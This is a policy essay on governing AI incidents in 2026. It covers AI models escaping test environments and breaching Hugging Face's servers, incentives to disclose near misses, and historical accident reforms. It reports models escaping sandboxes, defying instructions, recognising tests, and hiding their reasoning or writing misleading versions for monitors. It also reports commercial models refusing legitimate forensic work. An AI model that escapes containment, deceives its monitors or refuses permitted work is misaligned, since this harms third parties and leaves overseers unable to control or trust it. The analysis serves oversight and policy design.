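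Most criminals cannot get access to an internal model, but the model can still escape, as OpenAI's unreleased prototype did in July. It may also get less supervision. Saunders cites an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that the company closely monitored agents on its coding product, while models still under evaluation ran on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. Most rules apply only on release, which also gives companies a reason to do more of their work with unreleased models.

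The debate Mills describes began because employees were afraid of what they had built, and no rule seems to have caused it. The companies also know that internal use is dangerous. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Outsiders will find it hard to check how well either company supervises a model they cannot use.

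### A company decides whether to disclose a near miss

Suppose an AI developer finds that its model briefly entered another company's server during a test. The model did no damage and nobody else noticed. Announcing this would cost the developer $5 million in lost sales. If the developer keeps quiet, there is a 10 percent chance that someone finds out, and the apparent cover-up would then cost it $60 million. The expected cost of silence is $6 million, so the developer makes the announcement.

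Then a panic leads the government to suspend any model involved in an incident, which would cost the developer another $45 million. Announcing the near miss now costs $50 million. The expected cost of silence is 10 percent of $105 million, or $10.5 million, so the developer keeps quiet. The government can change this calculation in several ways:

| Policy | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of silence | Developer's choice |
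|---|---|---|---|
| No suspensions | $5 million | $6 million | Disclose |
| Suspension after any known incident | $50 million | $10.5 million | Keep quiet |
| The same, plus a $400 million fine for concealment | $50 million | $50.5 million | Disclose |
| Suspension, with inspections that raise the chance of discovery to 50% | $50 million | $52.5 million | Disclose |
| Suspension only after concealment | $5 million | $10.5 million | Disclose |

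The last policy needs neither a huge fine nor many inspectors, and aviation's confidential reporting schemes use a similar idea. However, low fines for reported near misses give developers less reason to prevent them. The government can reduce this problem by protecting the report while still punishing serious carelessness that it discovers in other ways.

Harsh treatment of incidents also discourages companies from looking for them. Anthropic found its three break-ins only by searching old test runs. Under the second policy in the table, every case it found would have cost it $50 million or given it something to hide, and it could have avoided both by not searching.

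The events of 2026 only partly support this argument. Amazon's report of a jailbreak led to the June order against Anthropic, which should have made companies more cautious. But on July 20, according to Saunders, OpenAI voluntarily described earlier escapes, including one in which a model got out of its test environment in about an hour and submitted a code change to a public site. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face the next day is weaker evidence of openness, because Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI and the chance of discovery was therefore much higher than 10 percent.

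Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's law on frontier models, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure but added, "The law shouldn't give them a choice." Compulsory reporting removes the legal choice, but it still depends on someone inside the company recognising an incident and being willing to report it.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside assessor, METR.

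OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but Forlini notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that it did not disclose the specific reasons for the firings.

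Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, says the investigation began after a September article about Astra, a new model whose design reportedly made its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI suspected the researchers of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks, since police had recently arrested a man accused of bugging one of its meeting rooms.

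The researchers deny leaking anything. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that they were not the source of the Astra article, which had hurt their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that people cannot monitor. Each also answered a separate accusation:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over the way he had communicated with METR, although "Talking to METR was my job."
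- Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. She once opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes.
- Balesni had been discussing the monitoring commitments with other organisations. He said senior people at OpenAI knew about this, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

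Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies in force at the time. Both accounts could be partly true, because the letter says OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. Someone could have done their job in good faith and still have broken a rule as the security team understood it.

The effect on colleagues depends less on whether the dismissals were justified. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe, and may avoid all of them. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help either way. They also fear that OpenAI will use the case as a reason to give outside auditors less access. OpenAI denies that it has abandoned its safety commitments.

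Companies need employees who will warn of failures they see coming, and executives who will listen. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports on an October 29 letter to OpenAI in which twenty House Democrats said two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the breach. The letter, citing the *New York Times*, says the executives replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. By this account, the employees' warnings made little difference.

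Nobody has measured whether OpenAI's employees now say less. More than two dozen people spoke to Axios in the weeks after the dismissals, so fear has not stopped everyone at the two companies from talking. But they spoke anonymously to a journalist, who cannot inspect a test environment or order a change to it.

### How Hugging Face lost access to American models

Safeguards designed to stop attackers can also stop the people investigating an attack. After the July breach, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. It wanted an AI model to reconstruct the attack, which meant giving the model real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face reports that it first tried commercial models, which blocked these requests because their filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

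The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours, when it would normally have taken days. Running the model there also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Saunders, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, identifies the models that refused as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. The attacker was an OpenAI system running without its usual filters.

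The episode shows how broad filters can hinder defenders, but nobody has shown that the June order caused the refusals. Although Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a stricter filter, security researchers had complained about its refusals as soon as it first came out, before the order, and the older Opus model refused too.

Hugging Face also hadn't applied to the programmes through which OpenAI and Anthropic loosen restrictions for vetted security professionals. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers this the company's mistake. Saunders accepts the point but objects that a company under attack can get help only if it has already applied to a private firm that doesn't publish its criteria. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme.

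There is no easy technical fix, because if a model helps anyone who convincingly claims to be investigating an attack, attackers will make the same claim. Vetting people in advance avoids this, but it helps small organisations only if they know about it and can get through it quickly. Setting up a replacement in the middle of an attack would have been much harder for a hospital without AI engineers than it was for Hugging Face.

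A practitioner quoted by SC Media still uses Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis. Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models, and advises others to have a capable model ready on their own computers.

### Rules that outlast their reasons

An early rule is hard to replace even when most people can see its faults. By the time a better idea appears, companies have paid for compliance, officials have built careers around enforcement, and legislators have turned to other issues. Cookie notices, which Klonick discusses, are one example.

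Officials also have a reason to keep old rules, because people would blame them for an accident after they removed a rule but would hardly notice if they kept a useless one. American airports began requiring passengers to take off their shoes in 2006, in response to a failed shoe bombing in 2001, and dropped the general requirement only in 2025.

Expiry dates help less than one might hope. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It briefly extended the deadline, then made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. Supporters can argue that Congress decided this carefully, after four years of experience. The other two lapsed in 2020, so expiry dates can eventually work if Congress keeps setting new ones.

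Delay also becomes entrenched, which weakens the lock-in argument against early rules. If a country has no rule on internal testing, companies build their working methods around its absence and will resist a later rule too. Early rules are not always permanent either. Congress, for example, eased the toy-testing law after three years. The risk of lock-in is therefore a better reason to make an early rule easy to revise than to have no rule.

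### Does a false alarm make people ignore the next one?

Many people believe that false alarms weaken responses to later warnings, but research gives mixed results. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described experiments in which volunteers expected an electric shock that the experimenter then cancelled. The volunteers showed weaker signs of fear at the next warning.

Evidence from real disasters, most of it about tornadoes, is mixed. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in false alarms, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent.

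In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people said they took shelter. People also had little idea what the rate was. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) studied two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996 but came ashore elsewhere, and they also found little sign that the first false alarm had discouraged people from evacuating for the second.

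Death counts are more reliable than people's reports of their own behaviour, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. The surveys measure behaviour more directly but depend on honest answers. False alarms probably have some effect in some circumstances, and carefully explaining why the danger did not arrive may reduce it.

A family can shelter from a tornado for half an hour at almost no cost, while suspending a widely used AI model may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If acting on a warning prevents all the damage, a warning that is right one time in four is worth acting on when doing so costs less than a quarter of that damage. People will therefore tolerate fewer false alarms about AI than about tornadoes.

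False alarms about AI are also harder to identify. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have since cited the episode as a false alarm, though OpenAI could reply that it had bought time to check. A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster looks the same afterwards as a warning about nothing. Many people, for example, remember the computer repairs made before the year 2000 as unnecessary.

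### The case for a broad halt

All these arguments assume that a narrower measure would have worked. People who expect humans to lose control of AI reject that assumption. They think the danger comes from developing ever more capable systems that nobody knows how to control. To them, halting that development is the targeted measure, and better passwords or audits would leave the cause in place.

*Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, disputes the common view that developers can avoid harm by testing a model and not releasing it if it turns out to be dangerous. Testing an agent means running it and, sooner or later, giving it access to a computer, so a model capable enough to break out can do damage during the test. Some of the OpenAI agents involved in the July breach were still in training, so the danger can begin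 even before formal testing.

A test can reveal a dangerous ability or goal, but it cannot prove that a model has none, and models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour. Engineers also cannot check a model's goals by inspecting its weights, because they mostly do not understand what the numbers mean. Bilge concludes that testing is not a reliable way to prevent the worst outcomes.

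Others share much of this diagnosis. Foundation for American Innovation's *Control Failure* treats the inability to control AI as a more important lesson of the breach than the models' skill at hacking. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* predicts that making computer security strong enough to contain AI reliably will take years, while AI abilities advance much faster. In *AI models' loss of human control sparks 'told-you-so' moment*, Nate Soares draws the same conclusion as ControlAI. He calls the breach a warning "to not make them smarter" and says this will probably require global cooperation.

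On this view, calls for precision help companies delay. Investigators trace an escape to a particular flaw, the company fixes it, and everyone agrees that the fix addressed the cause. The company then trains a more capable model, which finds another flaw. An OpenAI employee told *Time* that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do." Each investigation can be careful and honest while the underlying danger grows. Regulators also waited for a targeted fix after the first 737 MAX crash, when grounding the plane would have saved the 157 people killed in the second.

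A halt can apply to only some AI work. ControlAI wants to ban the development of superintelligence, which would not affect the bank's agent. Companies have also accepted limited halts. Bilge reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. By late October, according to the House Democrats' letter, it had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Democrats asked it to maintain that pause until independent oversight exists.

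### The reply, and what the two sides would need to show

Klonick proposes regulating careless companies, which does not depend on believing that models are about to go rogue. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also favours a narrower remedy. He wants compulsory public reports of attacks by AI agents but stopped short of supporting the kill-switch bill, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* (2026).

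A second reply is that some developers might ignore a halt. If American companies stop and others continue, the others will eventually have the most capable models, and they may be less careful. A worldwide halt would avoid this, but governments would have to detect secret training and agree on how to respond.

When the possible harm is the death of everyone, the money spent on a measure matters much less than how much risk it leaves. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if nobody acts. With invented figures for how well each measure works, the remaining risk might be:

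| Measure | Share of the risk it prevents | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted measures that work badly | 20% | 8% |
| Targeted measures that work well | 90% | 1% |
| Halt that only American companies obey | 40% | 6% |
| Halt that every major developer obeys | 95% | 0.5% |

Even the partial halt is better than targeted measures that work badly. If the measures work well, only a worldwide halt leaves less risk. A partial halt could also leave more risk than the table shows if it gives reckless developers the lead. Both sides can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about every figure in the second column.

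People disagree about whether the models in July defied their instructions or followed bad ones. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said the model "was doing what it was asked." Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked the public instructions for the test and found that they prohibited solving a task by an unrelated technique. This is strong but incomplete evidence of defiance, because OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it used. Better instructions would help if the original ones were at fault, but would help much less if the models ignored clear instructions.

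The two sides also disagree about whether monitoring can keep up. OpenAI said in October that when it ran its new monitors on the July records, they flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead. That supports the targeted approach, although an attack is easier to catch when the monitor's designers already know about it. Against this, Mills cites insiders who say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people watching them. Korbak and colleagues, who want to preserve monitoring, agree that it is getting harder. OpenAI's agents escaped a secure environment again in September, after the company had tightened its controls.

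If developers isolate and monitor their tests properly and escapes stop even as models improve, targeted measures deserve more confidence. If escapes continue under good controls, or models learn to deceive the monitors, the case for a halt is much stronger. Supporters of a halt object that running this test could end in the catastrophe it is meant to rule out. One way to limit that danger is to pause the training of more capable models until their developers pass an independent check of containment and monitoring. OpenAI's published policy already commits it to stop developing a model with critical hacking abilities until its safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI decides for itself when that condition applies.

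## Accidents that led to well-aimed reform, and preparation for the next AI incident

Some accidents have led to measures that addressed the cause without imposing too great a burden. Five such accidents, involving a medicine, a vaccine, an airliner, a nuclear plant and a self-driving taxi, offer ideas for preparing for the next AI incident.

### The poisonous medicine of 1937

Sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, had proved safe as a tablet or powder. In 1937 a Tennessee company, S.E. Massengill, wanted to sell it as a liquid, and its chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). Massengill shipped it across the country that September as Elixir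 Sulfanilamide. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats.

The law at the time did not require safety tests or even forbid the sale of a poisonous medicine. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which made the label false. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA could not have seized it.

Inspectors recovered all but 47 pints of the 240 gallons. Those 47 pints killed 105 people, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug*. At the same rate, the rest would have killed about 4,200 more. That is an upper limit, because newspaper and radio warnings would have stopped many people from taking it.

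A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years. According to FDA's *1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, the disaster reshaped the bill's drug provisions and got it passed. A new section required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it, a step Massengill had skipped. Congress could act within eight months because it already had a bill, but it wrote this section, the most important part, after learning what had caused the disaster.

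The law's best-known success was keeping thalidomide off the American market, though Frances Kelsey's persistence also played a large part. Thalidomide affected several thousand children in West Germany and, by the official count, 17 in the United States.

### The Cutter polio vaccine

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained virus that manufacturers had treated with formaldehyde to make it harmless. The US government licensed the vaccine on April 12, 1955, the day scientists announced that it worked. Two weeks later, officials learned that six children had fallen ill with suspected polio after receiving vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California.

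The Surgeon General had Cutter recall its vaccine the next day, and then set up a national unit to track cases. On May 7 he recommended suspending the whole vaccination programme. Manufacturers began releasing vaccine again on May 13, under stricter safety standards. *The Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955* (Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, 1955) linked 204 cases and 11 deaths to Cutter's vaccine. More than half of the patients had not received the vaccine but had caught polio from someone who had, or from that person's contacts. A later government account, *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*, counts 260 cases.

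Investigators could single out Cutter because they knew which company's vaccine each child had received. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) gives a rate of 17 cases per 100,000 people who received Cutter's vaccine, and less than 1 per 100,000 for the other manufacturers. Among the paralysed recipients of Cutter's vaccine whose records were complete, 78 percent first lost movement in the injected limb, which coincidence could hardly explain.

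Investigators could not explain everything before vaccinations resumed. A few cases also pointed to one batch from another company, Wyeth, which withdrew what was left of it, but repeated laboratory tests never found live virus in that batch.

Manufacturers had often found live virus in vaccine batches that should have been safe, but they had to submit records to the government only for the batches they wanted to sell. The safety tests could also miss small amounts of virus. A seemingly trivial change of filters had enormous consequences, according to *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of a book by the vaccine researcher Paul Offit. The government demanded better tests, planned more factory inspections and later required a full production history.

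By November, Langmuir and colleagues had found no reason to suspect any batch released under the new standards. Time's *Polio Decline* reports that paralytic polio fell 80 percent over the vaccine's first four seasons. A long suspension would have been dangerous, because early results from 1955 showed that unvaccinated children were two to more than five times as likely as vaccinated children to get paralytic polio.

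The lawsuits that followed were less successful as policy. A jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but still had to pay damages, because its vaccine was not safe for its intended use. Treanor is convinced by Offit's argument that this precedent almost destroyed the American vaccine industry, which survived because of a national compensation scheme. Supporters of strict liability for AI should take this seriously, although AI companies would lose far more revenue by leaving the market than vaccine makers did.

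### TWA Flight 514

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975). The board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the crew had descended too early because their chart showed the altitude limits poorly and air traffic controllers used confusing terms.

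Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), in NASA's CALLBACK, the crew reported it through United's new anonymous programme. United warned its own pilots and told the FAA, but there was no established way to warn other airlines.

The FAA then set up a national reporting programme, which received no reports in six months, according to AOPA's *Secret is safe*. The pilots' union said the reports could not go to the FAA because it also punished pilots. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, took over the programme in April 1976, and the FAA paid for it.

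NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports. *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) explains that someone who breaks a rule unintentionally escapes a fine or suspension by filing a report within 10 days. This protection does not apply if the case involves a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, or if the FAA has found the person in violation over the previous five years.

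By 1996 NASA had handled more than 338,000 reports without revealing who sent any of them. The total has since passed two million. AOPA, a pilots' association, says the reports helped establish clearer wording for telling a crew what altitude to hold during an approach. Confusion over this kind of instruction led to the TWA crash.

These numbers show that pilots use the system, but not how many lives it has saved. The FAA also began requiring airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are getting too close to the ground. These devices probably explain much of the later decline in similar crashes.

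### The nuclear operators' own inspectors

In the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, a valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its October 1979 report put more weight on poor training, confusing procedures and complacency than on the equipment.

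It also found that in 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the cooling. That reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but these had not reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

The commission wanted the industry to set its own safety standards and inspect its own plants, in addition to government regulation. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to every plant about every two years and grades them. INPO keeps the grades confidential but shares them with the utilities' chief executives. The nuclear insurer uses them to set premiums.

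The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that competitors agreed to this because Three Mile Island had damaged every nuclear company's reputation, which gave each a reason to care how the others ran their plants.

Automatic emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. The reactors' output rose from less than 60 percent of their maximum in 1980 to around 90 percent by the early 2000s. Stricter government rules and the sale of many plants to more experienced operators contributed, so INPO was responsible for only part of the improvement.

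INPO also depended on the government's power to punish. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility's board that its management was at fault, and the top executives soon left. AI companies could copy INPO's inspections, but they might ignore the results, as Peach Bottom did, if no regulator backed the inspections.

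### California suspends Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, because its software had misclassified the type of collision.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them. The DMV said Cruise had not shown it footage of a car dragging a pedestrian at their first meeting, but Cruise said it had played the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a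 false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

Cruise changed the software in 950 cars but never resumed its driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Cruise's competitor Waymo kept operating in California throughout. Kusano and colleagues, Waymo researchers, reported in 2025 that Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver, with 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo has an interest in that result, but if it is roughly right, suspending every robotaxi would have put more pedestrians at risk.

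The suspension achieved its immediate purpose of preventing a repeat of the accident by Cruise's driverless taxis. It provides no evidence on whether the new software would have worked, because Cruise never tested that software in a driverless service.

### What recurs in the five cases

| Case | Warning before the accident | What made a narrow response possible | Time from accident to main measure |
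|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | Medical journals had reported that the solvent was toxic | A laboratory identified the poison | 8 months |
| Cutter vaccine | Manufacturers had found live virus in treated batches | Records linked each case to a manufacturer | 17 days from the first reports to the new standards |
| TWA 514 | A United crew had nearly hit the same mountain | Pilots could explain why they had descended early | 16 months |
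| Three Mile Island | A similar valve had stuck open in Ohio | A commission could compel witnesses to testify | 9 months |
| Cruise | A Cruise taxi had hit a fire engine in August | Each company had its own permits | 22 days |

In every case, somebody had useful information before the accident but did not act on it or could not get it to the right people. Hindsight makes those warnings look clearer than they were, since presumably many others came to nothing. Officials responded quickly only where they already had a power they could use on one company, and the broader reforms took months.

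The book *Policy Shock* (2017) compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. In its closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) point out that some crises, perhaps including Hurricane Katrina, produce little regulatory change, and that some important reforms, such as the American programme against acid rain, happen without a crisis. They therefore study how regulation changes after a crisis, not whether it does.

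*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014), a presentation of the project, lists what makes a response significant instead of cosmetic. It helps if the government has already worked on a stalled reform, if the harm is severe and has clear victims and villains, if people feel that it could happen to them, and if similar events keep occurring. A persuasive account of the crisis also helps. Even then, the process often takes a decade or more.

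Most of these conditions make reform more likely without making it better aimed. A clear villain and a persuasive story can also produce a law that misses the cause. Balleisen's advice to policymakers is more useful for aiming reform. He suggests that they consider a permanent, independent agency to investigate crises, look at every available type of measure, weigh the risks each would create, and plan to revise whatever they adopt. In *Recalibrating Risk*, Wiener (2014), another member of the project, distinguishes learning how to prepare for a crisis from preparing to learn from one. Governments can prepare to learn from the next crisis without knowing what it will be.

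These five cases were chosen because they succeeded, so they cannot show how often accidents lead to good reform. Some of the same features appear in failures. The FAA, for example, could have grounded the 737 MAX on its own authority after the first crash, but it waited for a second. American railways copied NASA's reporting system and had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

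### Should laws made in a crisis expire?

Carpenter and Sin (2007) observe in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* that scholars of regulation often claim that tragedies produce new laws. In this "tragedy narrative", an alternative to capture theory, public outrage makes officials act. Law professors Roberta Romano of Yale and John Coffee of Columbia disagree about whether outrage leads to good laws. Their dispute is about financial regulation, but it applies to any rule made in a hurry.

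Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012) that laws made in financial crises are usually poorly designed. Legislators do not yet understand what went wrong, so they adopt existing proposals, and the resulting laws are very hard to change. One of her main examples is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which became law five weeks after the telephone company WorldCom revealed a huge accounting fraud. One provision stopped accounting firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, although most research had found that such services did not make audits worse.

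The law also cost more than regulators had predicted. They expected companies to spend an average of about $91,000 a year reviewing their financial controls, but a 2005 survey of larger companies put the first-year cost above $4 million. Romano wants crisis laws to expire after a few years unless Congress reviews them and passes them again. By then, legislators would know more about the crisis and the law's effects.

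In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), Coffee replies that this would let the industry decide. Drawing on Mancur Olson, he argues that scattered investors and taxpayers can outweigh a well-organised industry only while a crisis has their attention, because lobbyists keep working after the public loses interest. He thinks it is better to pass an imperfect law during the crisis than to wait for a better one that will never pass.

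The later history of the Dodd-Frank banking law supports him. In 2018, ten years after the financial crisis, Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face the law's strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion and whose chief executive had lobbied for a higher threshold, collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review found that weaker rules and supervision had contributed, although the bank's managers had also made basic mistakes.

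The main question is how often Congress would renew a law that works. Suppose a crisis law has a 70 percent chance of being good, with a net benefit of $100 million a year, and a 30 percent chance of being bad, with a net loss of the same size. Suppose also that if the law is permanent, Congress would keep a good law and repeal a bad one only 20 percent of the time. The permanent law's expected value is then $70 million minus $24 million, or $46 million a year.

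If the law has an expiry date and Congress renews a bad law 20 percent of the time, expected losses fall to $6 million. But Congress would have to renew a good law at least 74 percent of the time for the expiry date to be worthwhile. Romano would presumably expect Congress to meet that threshold, while Coffee would expect lobbyists to block many renewals.

A mandatory review that leaves the law in force would address much of Romano's concern without giving the industry an easy victory. Expiry dates make more sense for emergency orders, because an official can renew an order in an afternoon, while renewing a law takes a majority in both houses of Congress.

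### Incident reporting for AI

Incident reporting is meant to prevent failures to pass on a warning, like those after the United and Davis-Besse near misses. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identify seven choices that designers of a reporting system have to make.

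The first choice, the goal, affects the others. A system can help people learn from failures or hold someone accountable for them, but few systems do both well, because people who expect punishment report less. This suggests having two systems for AI:

| Choice | System for accountability | System for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find out who is responsible | Prevent similar failures |
| Who reports, and to whom | Developers, to a regulator | Employees, testers and users, to a body that cannot punish them |
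| Type of incident | Serious safety and security failures and violations of rights | Mainly safety failures |
| How far it has gone | Actual harm, or entry into an outsider's systems | Near misses and hazards too |
| Enforcement | Compulsory, with penalties | Voluntary, with legal protection |
| Anonymity | The regulator knows who reported | Confidential |
| What happens next | Investigation, and orders if necessary | Quick alerts and published lessons |

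The entries are one possible design, and Wei and Heim leave several of these questions open. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recommends a similar division, with compulsory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. It warns that vague or very broad duties can discourage reporting or overwhelm officials with poor information.

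Serious accidents are rare, so a system for learning from incidents needs reports of near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. Compulsory reporting can also change how companies behave. In American states that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, identity theft complaints fell by about 10 percent on average. But some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then did not report them even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. An AI law that requires companies to report a loss of control only if someone is injured leaves a similar gap.

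Databases built from news stories are a poor substitute. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that a rise in stories can mean more danger, more use of AI or just more interest from journalists. The best-known database held only 75 self-driving car incidents from more than ten years, recorded on average 170 days late. California makes companies report both collisions and miles driven without a human at the wheel, so anyone can calculate a collision rate. A similar calculation from Anthropic's review of its own tests gives about one break-in per 47,000 runs.

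Reporting could also make some things worse. A published report about a security flaw can teach attackers how to exploit it. A body that depends on companies' goodwill may grow too close to them, which Wei and Heim link to the risk of capture. It is also unclear whether AI companies would cooperate as airlines did. They compete fiercely over technical secrets, and most of their employees have no union to help run a reporting scheme or defend those who use it.

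Governments have begun to make incident reporting compulsory. In July 2025 only China and the European Union required incident reports on general-purpose AI. California has since required large developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The US government's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for better incident response, but mainly for security incidents. No government appears to have built an AI version of NASA's confidential reporting system by December 2026.

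### An independent investigation board

When an AI model does damage, its developer usually holds the records, runs the investigation and decides what to publish. An investigation board reduces this dependence on the developer. The NTSB cannot fine an airline or change a rule. Wei and Heim think this helps the board, because companies are more willing to take part when the investigator cannot punish them.

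Such a board could have investigated several disputes from 2026. For example, it could have tested whether the June jailbreak gave attackers anything new, or obtained the exact instructions OpenAI gave its models before the Hugging Face breach. The law would have to give the board a right to see logs and unreleased models and require companies to preserve them, because voluntary cooperation would not be enough from a company facing lawsuits.

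A board might slow down reform. The NTSB took almost a year to finish its report on TWA 514, and an AI developer may replace a model more than once in that time. Officials could also use an unfinished investigation as an excuse to wait. Publishing the basic facts after 30 days, as the NTSB often does, would reduce both problems. A board also does not have to settle every question of blame before it recommends changes. The NTSB's members disagreed about how much responsibility the controllers had for the TWA crash, but the confusing terms needed fixing either way.

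The closest American precedent for an AI incident board was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up in 2022. In a 2024 report, the board blamed avoidable errors by Microsoft for a Chinese break-in to the company's email service. But it had no power to compel evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone networks. An AI board would be safer if Congress established it by law, because a president can abolish a board that an earlier president set up.

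By December 2026 Congress had not done so. Some existing bodies can investigate AI in their own fields. The NTSB, for example, has examined crashes involving self-driving cars. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by providing for inspectors who investigate self-driving incidents without assigning blame, though the government did not plan to bring the full system into force until 2027.

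### Measures drafted in advance

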